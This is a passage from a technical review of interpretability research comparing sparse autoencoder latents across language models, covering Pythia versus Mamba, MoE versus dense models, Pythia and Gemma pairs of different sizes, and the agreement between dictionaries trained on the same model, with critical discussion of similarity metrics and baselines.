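The factor $F_a$ controls how much of the old state is kept, and $F_b$ determines what the current token adds to it. Both depend on the input, so the model can keep a name for a long time and discard a comma immediately. The block reads a result from the state, multiplies it by a gate computed from the current token, and adds it to the residual stream.

Mamba has a residual stream, as transformers do, so researchers can train sparse autoencoders at the same kind of location in both architectures. Comparing neurons makes less sense, because one Mamba block replaces both the attention and MLP layers of a transformer.

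Wang and colleagues compared Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers, with Mamba-130M, which has 24. Both models were trained on the Pile, share a tokenizer and have a residual stream of 768 dimensions. The researchers trained a dictionary of 24,576 latents at every layer, for a total of 294,912 in Pythia and twice as many in Mamba. They ran 1 million tokens from SlimPajama, another text collection, through both models. For each Pythia latent, they found the highest correlation between its activations and those of any Mamba latent from any layer.

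These best matches averaged 0.681. More than 55% of Pythia latents had a match above 0.7, and more than 25% had one above 0.95. To find the chance level, the researchers replaced Mamba's dictionaries with random ones that had the same number of latents and sparsity, and estimated that the average would exceed 0.196 less than 1% of the time. Neurons averaged 0.291 against a chance level of 0.078, and fewer than 15% had a match above 0.4.

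Matched latents also occur at similar relative depths. The best match for a latent in Pythia's layer *l* is most often near layer 2*l* of Mamba, which has twice as many layers.

### Separating architecture from random variation

Even two dictionaries trained on one model would not match perfectly, so an average of 0.681 does not show how much the architecture matters. Wang and colleagues therefore ran two more comparisons. One matched Pythia with a second Pythia model that had different starting weights and a different training data order. The other matched Pythia's dictionaries with a second set trained on the original Pythia model.

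The table shows how the average score changed when the researchers varied one part of the experiment at a time. Retraining only the dictionaries lowered the score from a perfect 1 to 0.806. Retraining the transformer as well lowered it to 0.725, and changing the architecture lowered it to 0.681. The last drop, 0.044, is about a seventh of the total drop from 1.

| Setting | Pythia and Mamba | Two Pythia models | Same Pythia model | Gap from architecture |
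|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 | 0.044 |
| Half the sparsity penalty | 0.673 | 0.717 | 0.800 | 0.044 |
| Double the sparsity penalty | 0.720 | 0.766 | 0.833 | 0.046 |
| Dictionaries twice as large | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 | 0.032 |
| Fixed number of active latents | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 | 0.037 |
| Computer code as the test text | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 | 0.037 |
| Web pages as the test text | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
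| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 | 0.055 |

Within each column, the averages vary by 0.15 to 0.17 across the settings, but the gap between the first two columns stays between 0.02 and 0.055, so the gap is more informative than any single average. Wang and colleagues also calculated the gap for each latent separately. For more than 60% of Pythia latents, the best match in Mamba scored within 0.05 of the best match in the second Pythia model. For 90%, the Mamba score was between 0.23 lower and 0.07 higher than the second Pythia score.

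The gap may understate the effect of architecture, because Mamba has twice as many layers with dictionaries, which gives a Pythia latent twice as many possible partners there as in a second Pythia model. The result also depends on the search direction. Searching Pythia for partners to Mamba's latents gives an average of 0.74, higher than the score for two Pythia models. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's larger share of simple latents, which match easily. They did not compare two Mamba models, so there is no figure for how much of Mamba's variation comes from the seed.

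RWKV, a third architecture that combines features of transformers and recurrent networks, matched Pythia less well. Matching Pythia's latents to those of RWKV-169M gave an average of 0.61, and matching in the other direction gave 0.49. Both figures are far above the chance level in the main experiment, but without a second RWKV model it is unclear whether the architecture or poorer dictionaries lowered them. The small gap for Mamba may therefore not hold for other architectures.

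### Simple latents match best

The most highly correlated latents mostly respond to a single word, prefix, digit or punctuation mark. A Pythia latent and a Mamba latent that both fire on the phrase "more or less" have a correlation of 0.830. In another pair, with a correlation of 0.682, one latent fires on "in" before a place and the other on "in" before a place or a time. Latents for broader themes usually have correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. For instance, two latents may both respond to books and other works, but one responds more strongly to titles and the other to parts of a text. Most latents with correlations below about 0.2 have no recognisable meaning.

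To check this pattern on more latents, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the complexity of each latent from the ten passages that activated it most. Latents rated as more complex tended to have weaker matches in both Mamba and the second Pythia model. The ratings are a rough guide at best, since on 64 latents they explained only 29% of the variation in human experts' scores.

A weak match is ambiguous when a latent is complex, because two latents for the same broad idea can correlate no better than latents for different ideas. Wang and colleagues could not identify a single latent specific to one architecture for this reason. Subtracting the score for two Pythia models helps, since a complex latent should score low in both comparisons, but it can't show whether an individual latent that matches poorly in both is specific to one architecture.

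### The same induction algorithm, one token later

Two models could share latents but use them differently, so Wang and colleagues also compared the circuits for induction. In induction, if a text contains "Ada Vexley" and later "Ada" again, a language model tends to predict "Vexley". In a transformer, one attention head copies information about "Ada" into the vector at "Vexley". When "Ada" appears again, a second head finds that position and copies "Vexley" into the prediction.

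To find the corresponding parts of Mamba, the researchers used path patching. They ran the model on an original text and on a version with a different surname, then replaced one component's activity in the original run with its activity from the altered run and measured how far the logit of the correct surname fell. They tested 128 random sequences at each of five distances, from 8 to 128 tokens, between the two occurrences of the first name. Replacing the state in layer 17 lowered the logit by 8 to 10 points at every distance. Layer 20 had an effect of 2 points or less, and most other layers had almost none, although layer 12 had an effect of about 2 points at the two longest distances.

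They then tested where the surname enters layer 17's state. Replacing the input to the state at the surname had almost no effect, while replacing it one token later lowered the logit by 9 to 17 points. The short convolution causes the delay. At the token after "Vexley", its window still covers both names, and it writes them into the state together. In "Ada Vexley laughed", Mamba therefore stores the link between the names at "laughed", whereas a transformer stores it at "Vexley". Wang and colleagues call this the off-by-one motif. They saw the same delay in a second task, working out who received a gift. They do not know why it occurs, since nothing in the architecture prevents Mamba from storing the information at once.

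Both models store what followed a token and retrieve it when the token recurs, but they use different parts to do this. That fits the weak universality of Chughtai and colleagues, in which models share a method but implement it differently. The evidence covers only two tasks and includes no numerical measure of how similar the circuits are. The patches replaced Mamba's own components, so they do not test whether the latents that match across the two models take part in induction.

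### Later comparisons of architectures

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared sparse autoencoder latents from Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They recorded only whether each latent was on or off for each token, then scored pairs of latents by the Jaccard index, the number of tokens on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one fires. They report that 99.98% of Mamba's latents align with a Pythia latent.

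That figure depends entirely on the threshold. The best-match scores all lay between 0.234 and 0.411, and the researchers chose 0.35 as the cutoff for alignment after seeing this range. At 0.35, two latents agree on about a third of the tokens on which either fires. The researchers did not measure how high random pairs score, which depends on how often the latents fire. Two unrelated latents that each fired on 55% of tokens would have an index of 0.38. The maximum of 0.411 is also strange, because Wang and colleagues found that more than a quarter of latents had nearly perfect matches, many of them for single tokens. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge another problem, which is that the dictionaries differ in size, with 12,288 latents for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia. Because of these problems, the study adds little support to the earlier result.

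In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) controlled training more tightly. They trained two five-layer models from scratch on the same 1 billion tokens of scientific papers, computer code and children's-style stories. One was an ordinary (dense) transformer, and the other was a mixture of experts (MoE), which replaces each MLP with several smaller networks and sends each token to only a few of them. Both used the same number of parameters per token.

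They trained a crosscoder instead of matching two dictionaries. A crosscoder has one set of latents for both models, but each latent has a separate decoder direction in each model. If a latent's direction is much longer in one model, the latent belongs mainly to that model. They counted a latent as shared when the shorter direction was at least 60% as long as the longer one. By this rule, 18,940 latents (82%) were shared, 3,226 belonged to the dense model and 910 belonged to the mixture of experts.

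These counts are hard to interpret. In a first attempt, many latents counted as shared although their directions in the two models were nearly perpendicular, and Chaudhari and colleagues concluded that the method was overstating what the models had in common. But the axes of separately trained models are arbitrary, so truly shared features could also have perpendicular directions. The researchers then forced some latents to use the same direction in both models, which guarantees that those latents count as shared. Even then, the latents did not fall into three clear groups, so the boundaries at 60% are somewhat arbitrary. Without a crosscoder for two dense models from different seeds, we also cannot tell how many of the 3,226 dense-only latents result from the architecture.

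### What could cause the matches

The match between the one-layer transformers shows that many latents do not depend on a particular set of starting weights, and the match between Pythia and Mamba shows that many do not depend on attention. In both experiments, the models shared their training text, their tokenizer and the task of predicting the next token, and the researchers used the same kind of autoencoder for both models. Any of these could explain the matches. Nagaraj and colleagues conclude that the statistical structure of language matters most, but they didn't vary the text, so their experiment cannot separate its effect from those of the other shared factors.

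Some matches between Pythia and Mamba may not require trained models, because the single-token latents that match best are also the kind that appeared in the transformer with shuffled weights. Wang and colleagues used random dictionaries to measure chance agreement, but this does not show how well dictionaries trained on shuffled versions of the two models would match. Those dictionaries would probably reproduce some of the correlations above 0.95. They would be less likely to reproduce the matches for phrases and themes, because latents of that kind had no clear equivalent in the shuffled transformer.

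Each main comparison also rests on very few models. Wang and colleagues measured hundreds of thousands of latents but used only one alternative Pythia model at each size, and another seed might have given a somewhat different gap. Researchers could now check this with the 45 new Pythia training runs from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025), which cover nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Most runs trained very similarly, but a few were outliers, which is a reason not to rely on a single pair. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), which maps a model's structure without dictionaries, also reports strong large-scale similarity among four small models from different seeds, along with differences that it does not trace.

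Small models make these experiments practical, but they also make agreement easier to find. Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer model partly because it probably has fewer features, so a modest dictionary might cover them all. Two dictionaries trained on the same larger model may each cover only some of its features, and not the same ones. In Llama 3 8B, dictionaries trained from two seeds shared only 30% of their latents, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). Wang and colleagues found that correlations rose at 2.8 billion parameters, but they matched each latent with its best partner from any layer, which is a more lenient test. They also compared only models of about the same size, so their results don't show whether a small model's features recur in a larger one.

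## Published dictionaries compared across model sizes

Testing whether a small model's features recur in a larger one requires dictionaries for both models. Training a dictionary for every layer takes a lot of computing, so two studies used dictionaries that other groups had already published. Lan and colleagues compared Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m and Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B, and Son and colleagues later studied the same Gemma pair. Both teams had to accept the dictionary sizes, training text and sparsity settings that the other groups had chosen.

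### Two Pythia models and two Gemma models

EleutherAI's dictionaries for the Pythia models have 32,768 latents at each layer and were trained on about 8 billion tokens of the Pile. Lan and colleagues compared each of the 6 layers of Pythia-70m with each of the 12 layers of Pythia-160m. To do this, they ran 100 passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, through both models, 30,000 tokens in total. Google's dictionaries for the Gemma models have 16,384 latents each, and they used 22,500 tokens to compare the Gemma pair.

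Their filters removed most of the pairs. They report that about 10 to 30% survived across their main experiments, and typically 20%. The counts they list for the Pythia models are somewhat lower. Excluding each model's first layer (layer 0), the counts range from 1,880 of 32,768 pairs (6%) to 7,553 (23%), and the average is 13%. The share that survives is not a good measure of similarity, because it is highest for layer 1 against layer 1, which is not among the layer pairs with the most similar geometry.

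Nearly every pair of Pythia layers outside layer 0 scored higher than at least 99 of 100 random pairings on both SVCCA and RSA. In the Gemma comparison, layer 11 of the smaller model and layer 21 of the larger one had an SVCCA of 0.70 and an RSA of 0.195, compared with averages of 0.009 and 0.0004 for random pairings.

Son and colleagues found slightly higher peaks for the same two Gemma models, with an SVCCA of 0.73 between layers 14 and 19 and a maximum RSA of 0.22. They used greedy one-to-one matching. When they let latents share partners, the peaks fell to 0.69 and 0.20. Random pairings had an average SVCCA between 0.005 and 0.034, depending on the layers.

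The two studies agree closely, so the result does not depend much on the matching rule. But they compared the same two models and most likely used the same public dictionaries, so their agreement is closer to a repeated measurement than to independent confirmation. Son and colleagues repeated one of their analyses five times, and the scores varied by less than 0.02. The calculation is therefore stable, but another pair of dictionaries might give different scores.

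### Middle layers have the most similar geometry

In both families, the highest scores come from layers near the middle of each model. Layers 1 to 3 of Pythia-70m match best with layers 4 to 7 of Pythia-160m, and the last layer of the smaller model is most similar to the later layers of the larger one. The best Gemma pairs are also at roughly similar relative depths. Layer 11 (42% of the way through its model) pairs with layer 21 (50%), and layer 14 (54%) pairs with layer 19 (45%).

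Son and colleagues report SVCCA scores of 0.64 to 0.71 for neighbouring pairs of middle layers, so the peak of 0.73 is not an isolated high value. Early layers score around 0.35, and layer 39 of Gemma-2-9B, near the end of the model, averages 0.37. RSA scores follow the same pattern, at 0.15 to 0.20 in the middle and below 0.08 at the edges.

Lan and colleagues suggest that early layers contain too little content to compare and that late layers are too specialised. Activation correlations make this explanation doubtful. Son and colleagues found the highest average correlations between paired latents in early and late layers (layer 2 of both models, layer 6 of both models, and layer 22 of the smaller model against layer 39 of the larger). Latents in these layers fire together at least as reliably as those in the middle, so the models do have comparable latents there, but the arrangement of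 their directions differs. Suvorikova and colleagues proved that, for dictionaries of a single model, similarity in firing and similarity in direction can vary independently.

One possible reason is that early latents mostly respond to particular tokens. Two models can both have a latent for "file" and one for "nature", but the distance between those latents need not be the same in both models. Latents for topics, which are more common in the middle layers, are related by meaning, and models that learn these relations may arrange the latents in similar ways. Neither study tested this explanation.

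### Why RSA stays near 0.2

RSA ranks distances, and for directions of length one these depend only on the angle θ between them:

$$\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta_{ij}$$

Cosines between random directions have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.021 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B and about 0.017 in the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma-2-9B. A relation between two latents that both models share can therefore be hard to distinguish from chance unless it is fairly strong.

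A simple model shows how strong it would have to be. Suppose each cosine is the sum of a part that both models share, with standard deviation *s*, and a part specific to one model, with standard deviation σ. Then approximately

$$\text{RSA} \approx \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \sigma^2}$$

If *s* is half of σ, RSA is 0.2, about the value in both studies. With σ near 0.02, the shared part would be about 0.01. On this reading, the two Gemma models share some of their fine geometry, but for a typical pair of latents the model-specific part is larger. The calculation can't show whether that part comes from the language models or from the dictionaries.

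SVCCA avoids most of this scatter because it keeps only the main axes of variation. Judging by the chance scores, it may have kept just one axis here, as with the Pythia topic groups. With about 3,000 pairs and ten axes, random pairings would score around 0.05, several times the reported 0.009. If it kept only one axis, an SVCCA score of 0.70 means that a latent's position on the main axis in one model explains 49% of the variation in its partner's position on the main axis in the other. That axis might account for only a small part of the total variation, so the two Gemma models could share one broad contrast, such as computer code versus prose, while differing in most of the detail.

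### Latents for one topic

A whole dictionary contains thousands of unrelated latents, so Lan and colleagues also compared latents for single topics. They had GPT-4 list keywords for each topic, such as "joy" and "rage" for emotions, and removed words that often mean something else. They assigned a latent to a topic if one of the topic's keywords was among the five tokens that activated the latent most. They did not count keywords inside longer words, such as "king" in "seeking".

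The table gives the scores for layer 3 of Pythia-70m against layer 5 of Pythia-160m. Every score is higher than nearly all of the 1,000 scores the researchers obtained by shuffling partners within the topic.

| Topic | Pairs | SVCCA | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
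| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

All the topics match better than chance, but their ranking is uncertain. If SVCCA used one axis, each score is an ordinary correlation, and 24 pairs leave a wide margin of error. The 95% intervals would be roughly 0.64 to 0.92 for emotions, 0.50 to 0.85 for countries and 0.25 to 0.69 for nature. The calendar keywords are a subset of the time keywords, so those two rows are not independent.

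Countries have the second-highest SVCCA but one of the lowest RSA scores. This could happen if the two models share one main contrast among the country latents but differ in which countries are close together. Month names have an RSA of 0.76 over 32 pairs, which fits the earlier finding that they form a circle in several models. But 32 latents for 12 months must include several for the same month, which would also raise RSA if those latents lay close together in both models.

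This problem affects the emotion latents too. In one of the two models, four of the 24 latents have "free" among their top tokens, four have "pain" and three have "smile". Lan and colleagues consider this spread even enough that no single word explains the result. However, their filter requires paired latents to share a top token, so it will mostly pair "free" latents in one model with "free" latents in the other. If the "free" latents lie close together in each model and away from the rest, that cluster alone could produce a high correlation along one axis.

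Shuffling partners within the topic breaks up word matches as well as individual pairs, so the test can't show whether the models arrange different emotions in the same way, for example with "hate" closer to "pain" than to "love". Keeping one latent per word would test this directly but would leave only about a dozen emotion pairs.

### Combined topics and phrases

Son and colleagues also ran the topic test on combinations of two topics. They had GPT-4o write three keyword lists for each topic, kept the unambiguous words that appeared in all three, and added more specific terms from WordNet, a database of word meanings. They then merged the two topics' lists. At layer 10 of both Gemma models, SVCCA was 0.62 for emotions with time, against 0.13 for shuffled pairs, and 0.63 for nature with people, against 0.17.

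The combination of countries and people did much worse, scoring 0.03 between layer 10 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger one, below the shuffled average of 0.13. Son and colleagues suggest that models are unlikely to group these two topics together during training. This explanation is not very convincing, because text about countries often mentions people. The comparison also used a different layer of the larger model than the two successful comparisons did, so the topics may not be the cause of the low score.

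The *p*-value of 0.02 reported for this result can't mean that the true pairing beat the shuffled ones, because its score was below their average. The score isn't clearly worse than chance either. If SVCCA used one axis, a shuffled average of 0.13 would correspond to about 40 pairs, and roughly 15% of random pairings would score below 0.03. The safest reading is that the test detected no similarity.

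Son and colleagues tested phrases by joining keywords from two topics, as in "happy child". They report results only for emotions combined with time. Layer 6 of Gemma-2-2B had an SVCCA score of 0.27 with layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and 0.53 with layer 10 of Gemma-2-9B. Shuffled pairs scored 0.02 in both cases. In the early layers, phrases scored much higher than either topic alone. The researchers conclude that early layers represent phrases more strongly than single words.

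The shuffled averages suggest another explanation. On one axis, a value of 0.02 would correspond to between 1,000 and 3,000 pairs, far more than the roughly 40 behind the values of 0.13. A group that large probably contains many kinds of latents, and a broad contrast among them could raise the score without any latent responding to a phrase. Supporting the conclusion would require showing that the latents fire on "happy child" but not on "happy" or "child" in other contexts.

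### When one axis hides a match

In the comparison of layer 2 of Pythia-70m with layer 3 of Pythia-160m, removing latents that shared a partner raised the SVCCA score from 0.03 to 0.35 and cut the number of pairs from 7,788 to 3,152. Lan and colleagues attribute the low initial score to noise from the shared partners, but most other layer pairs also had shared partners, and their scores changed only slightly after the same removal.

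Such a jump would be easy to explain if SVCCA used a single axis. Suppose the latents in both models vary along two axes, one separating code from prose and the other separating names from ordinary words, and their positions differ between the models only by a slight stretch along each axis. In the smaller model, the variance is 1.1 along the code axis and 1.0 along the name axis, and in the larger model these values are reversed. SVCCA with one axis would compare the smaller model's code axis with the larger model's name axis and give a score near zero, even though the arrangements are almost identical. With two axes, it would give a score of 1.

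Removing some pairs could change which axis comes first, so the score could jump from near zero to a moderate value without any change in the models. The same effect could explain the score of 0.03 for countries and people combined, because merging two topics changes the main axes. Reporting the score for different numbers of axes would show whether this happened.

The results also depend on the dictionaries. Lan and colleagues trained their own, which kept only 2 to 4% of their pairs, on about 1% as much text as EleutherAI's. Those for Pythia-70m still explained 70 to 82% of the variance in the model's activity, which looks like a good reconstruction. When they compared the two Pythia models with dictionaries of this kind, SVCCA was moderately high at some layers, but RSA was very low. Making both dictionaries larger had no clear effect. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct a model's activity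 well and still be a poor guide to what that model shares with another.

### Similarity and the size gap

Similarity might fall as the difference in size between two models grows, because a larger model has room for features that a smaller one lacks. The table lists the available comparisons.

| Models and study | Size ratio | Dictionaries | Pairs kept | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m and 160m (Lan and colleagues) | 2.3 | 32,768 latents each, 8 billion training tokens | 6–23% | Within topics: SVCCA 0.50–0.83, RSA 0.09–0.76 |
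| The same models, retrained dictionaries (Lan and colleagues) | 2.3 | About 16,000 and 24,000 latents, or 32,000 and 49,000; 100 million training tokens | About 2–4% | SVCCA moderately high at some layers, RSA very low |
| Gemma-2-2B and 9B (Lan and colleagues) | About 4 | 16,384 latents each | About 10–30% | SVCCA 0.70, RSA 0.195 |
| Gemma-2-2B and 9B (Son and colleagues) | About 4 | Published dictionaries | Not reported | SVCCA 0.73, RSA 0.22 |

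These results can't show how similarity changes with size ratio, because they cover only two ratios, each from a different model family, and the dictionaries differ in size and training. The share of surviving pairs differs severalfold between the first two rows, even though both compare the same two models, so a difference between the Pythia and Gemma scores could easily come from something other than size ratio. For example, the RSA for month names is 0.76 in the Pythia comparison and about 0.25 in the one by Son and colleagues, but the two comparisons also used different layers and chose latents differently.

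Model size may affect the scores separately from the size gap between the models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, two dictionaries of the same model tended to share more of their latents when the model was smaller. If so, the highest score to expect is lower for the Gemma pair, whose models are larger, than for the Pythia pair, and the Gemma pair could score lower even if the size gap had no effect.

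Other evidence points the opposite way. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares 23 models from several families without using dictionaries. It measures how similarly two models arrange the same set of items in a space based on how their outputs respond to small changes in internal activity. In late layers, this similarity rose by about 0.05 for each tenfold increase in the two models' average size, with most of the growth below 1 billion parameters. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, as in the study, the Gemma pair is about 40 times the size of the Pythia pair, so the trend would predict a gain of roughly 0.08, or less if growth slows above 1 billion parameters. The two effects could partly cancel out, and neither is related to the size gap between the two models in a pair.

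Using dictionaries of equal size can also bias the comparison. With 16,384 latents each, the Gemma-2-2B dictionary has about seven latents per residual-stream dimension, while the Gemma-2-9B dictionary has fewer than five. If the larger model has more features, its dictionary probably covers a smaller share of them, and some of the smaller model's latents may have no match for that reason alone. The SVCCA and RSA scores also exclude every latent that fails the filters, so a larger model could have thousands of features that the smaller one lacks without affecting either score.

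### Gaps of 56 and 64 times

In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) compared models that differ much more in size. They studied diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill in all positions over many steps instead of writing from left to right. The smallest, MDLM and SEDD, have 124 million parameters each. Dream has 7 billion and LLaDA has 8 billion.

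For each model, they chose the 50 latents that best separated two kinds of text, such as positive and negative film reviews. They did the same for topic and for formality. MDLM's latents have 768 dimensions and Dream's have 3,584, so the researchers multiplied each decoder direction by the model's unembedding matrix, which converts internal activity into a score for every token. They kept the roughly 42,000 tokens that both vocabularies contained. If $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the resulting vectors for two latents, scaled to length one, their similarity is the cosine

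$$\text{sim}(i,j) = v_i \cdot v_j$$

This compares only the tokens that two latents promote. It does not cover when the latents fire, how they are arranged, or what later layers do with them. The researchers found the best match for each latent among the 50 in the other model, then averaged the results over all three attributes and both search directions.

| Models | Size ratio | Method | Average best match | Highest single match |
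|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM and SEDD | 1 | Decoder directions | 0.08 | 0.125 |
| MDLM and Dream | 56 | Token scores | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| MDLM and LLaDA | 64 | Token scores | 0.15 | 0.47 |

In the table, models 56 times apart in size appear more alike than models of equal size. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, since MDLM, Dream and LLaDA use the same type of loss and SEDD uses another. But they compared the directions of MDLM and SEDD without aligning the models' axes. They argue that this is valid because the two models have the same architecture and the dictionaries come from corresponding layers. But separately trained models don't have the same axes just because they share an architecture, so the cosines would be close to chance even if the features matched perfectly.

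The score of 0.08 is almost exactly what would be expected by chance. Cosines between random directions in 768 dimensions have a standard deviation of 0.036, and the highest of 50 such values averages about 0.08. Comparing MDLM and SEDD by their token scores as well would have made the three rows comparable.

Chance may also explain part of the other two scores. Zhou and colleagues' baseline is the average similarity over all 2,500 pairs of latents, which is close to zero. The best of 50 matches would be well above that average even for unrelated latents. If the token-score vectors varied along only about 225 effective dimensions, chance alone would give an average best match of 0.15, but the actual number of dimensions is unknown. Comparing latents from unrelated attributes would have provided a better baseline. The highest matches, 0.47 and 0.54, are harder to attribute to chance.

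Low scores on this measure don't rule out shared features, because latents that fire together can have weakly correlated logit weights, as the Arabic pair did. Formality had the highest similarity in both cross-size comparisons. Zhou and colleagues point out that formality latents promote recognisable groups of tokens, such as contractions and punctuation, whereas sentiment depends on subtler vocabulary.

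The difference between 0.23 and 0.15 also provides little evidence about the effect of size, because the size gaps of 56 and 64 times are nearly the same. Dream and LLaDA differ in architecture and training, and either could explain the difference.

### Studies that cover a range of sizes

To measure the effect of the size gap, researchers would need several models from one family, with the same tokenizer and training text and dictionaries made the same way. Several 2026 studies cover a range of model sizes, but they measure properties of each dictionary separately instead of matching latents between models. Some of these properties change with model size.

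*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an autoencoder that learns how long each latent should stay active across tokens. The researchers trained one with 16,384 latents on each of ten models, including seven Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The median persistence coefficient rose from 0.125 in the smallest of the seven to 0.338 in the largest. The rank correlation between model size and median persistence was 0.89 within Pythia and 0.93 across all ten models.

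This could make features look less similar than they are. If a small model has a latent that fires on the word "football" and a large one has a latent that stays active throughout an article about football, their activations will correlate weakly across tokens. A study that paired latents by token-level correlation might report that similarity falls with size, when the models actually differ in how long they represent a topic.

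The number of easy matches may also fall as models grow. Wang and colleagues found that latents for a single token match best, and *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports that the share of these latents drops to about a third with each tenfold increase in model size. At that rate, a fourfold increase would roughly halve it. But the trend comes from only three models, and the share also depends on dictionary size. In GPT-2 Small, it rose from 0.8% to 1.48% as the number of latents grew from 4 to 32 times the number of dimensions. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports that the number of features grows with model size across four Llama and Qwen models from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, but it also allowed more latents to be active at once in the larger models.

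Existing dictionaries would allow a more direct test. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses Gemma Scope 2, a public collection for Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. The collection includes dictionaries with about 16,000 and 262,000 latents for all five models, at three levels of sparsity. Comparing the smallest model with each of the others would cover size ratios from about 4 to 100 within one family. Comparing neighbouring sizes would help separate the effect of the ratio from the effect of size itself, since the ratio is about 4 both between the 270 million and 1 billion models and between the 1 billion and 4 billion models.

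Such a test would still need to account for latents that a second dictionary of the same model would not reproduce. Training many dictionaries for a 27-billion-parameter model would take a lot of compute. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a possible shortcut, a classifier that uses six statistics to predict whether a latent will reappear when researchers retrain the dictionary. The statistics do not depend on the number of dimensions, so a classifier fitted on one model also works on larger models and on another family. Researchers could use the classifier to limit a comparison across sizes to the latents most likely to reappear, although these might also be the ones most likely to match between models.

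## How far two dictionaries of the same model agree

The agreement between two dictionaries trained separately on the same model is called the same-model ceiling, and a cross-model score is hard to interpret without it. Suppose a dictionary of one model shares 30% of its latents with a dictionary of another. This could mean that the models have mostly different features, but it is no evidence of a difference if two dictionaries of the first model would also share only 30%.

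The ceiling could be used to estimate what share of one model's features also exist in another. Suppose each dictionary captures any given feature of its model with probability *q*, and a share *s* of the first model's features also exist in the second. A latent in the first dictionary then has a partner in the second with probability *sq*. For two dictionaries of the same model, *s* is 1, so the ceiling is *q*, and dividing the cross-model share by it gives *s*. With a ceiling of 30% and a cross-model share of 24%, 80% of the first model's features would also exist in the second. The calculation assumes that each model has a definite set of features, which is disputed, and that all of them are equally easy to find, which is false.

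### Dictionaries that differ only in their seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries on the same model and the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. Both dictionaries describe the same activation space, so their latents can be compared directly using cosine similarity.

Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to match latents between two dictionaries, once by their encoder vectors, which determine when they fire, and once by their decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents, trained on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents by this test. Two dictionaries of 131,072 latents for an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

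Matching each latent to its nearest neighbour instead of a one-to-one partner left the shared fraction almost unchanged. The cosine similarities fall into two clusters, so most latents either have a close counterpart or have nothing similar.

Many of the unshared latents are still interpretable. The researchers had a language model describe each latent and then use the description to predict which passages would activate it. One latent fires on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and predictions based on its description were correct 86.5% of the time. The latent it was matched with in the other dictionary has a cosine of only 0.10 with it and fires on word fragments, often in other languages. A researcher with only the second dictionary might conclude that the model has no feature for these citations.

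Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more dictionaries of the Pythia model. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each new dictionary, only about 1% would be missing from all eight others (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013), but about 35% were. Some latents therefore reappear nearly every time and others almost never, so the simple correction above would be wrong for both groups. The latents that fire most often tend to reappear in all eight, although some frequent latents have no counterpart in any of them.

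### Size, type and starting weights

Agreement falls when a dictionary has more latents or more of them can be active at once, and it rises with longer training. In Pythia-160M, it is nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one. Dictionaries trained with the penalty on total activation that Bricken and colleagues used agree better than TopK dictionaries, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations at each token. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that more than 90% of latents were shared, but they used smaller dictionaries trained with the older penalty method.

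Dictionaries can also agree because they started from the same weights. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same random seed for every dictionary in Gemma Scope, its collection for the Gemma 2 models. Matches between neighbouring layers of a Gemma model may therefore be partly due to the shared starting weights. The comparisons of Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B are probably less affected, because the two models' vectors have different numbers of dimensions and the starting directions don't correspond.

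*Aligned Training* (2026) raises the same problem for archetypal autoencoders, which tie their latents to typical points in the data to improve stability. It attributes the improvement to shared starting weights. Its own method aligns each latent's encoder with its decoder, which increases agreement between seeds for both older and TopK dictionaries.

### A ceiling for the Pythia comparisons

Cosine similarity between decoder directions is a different measure from the SVCCA scores in most cross-model work, so a figure like 30% can't serve as the ceiling for those scores. To measure a ceiling with their own method, Lan and colleagues trained two sets of dictionaries on Pythia-70m from different seeds, using 100 million tokens of the RedPajama web collection. When they compared the two sets at the same layer, SVCCA averaged 0.376, whereas a dictionary compared with itself scores 1.

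This ceiling of 0.376 is lower than some of the cross-model scores it should limit, such as the 0.70 between the two Gemma models. This is probably because these dictionaries were trained on about 1% as much text as EleutherAI's, so the ceiling applies only to lightly trained dictionaries. Finding the ceiling for the published Pythia dictionaries would require training a second set on as much text as the first.

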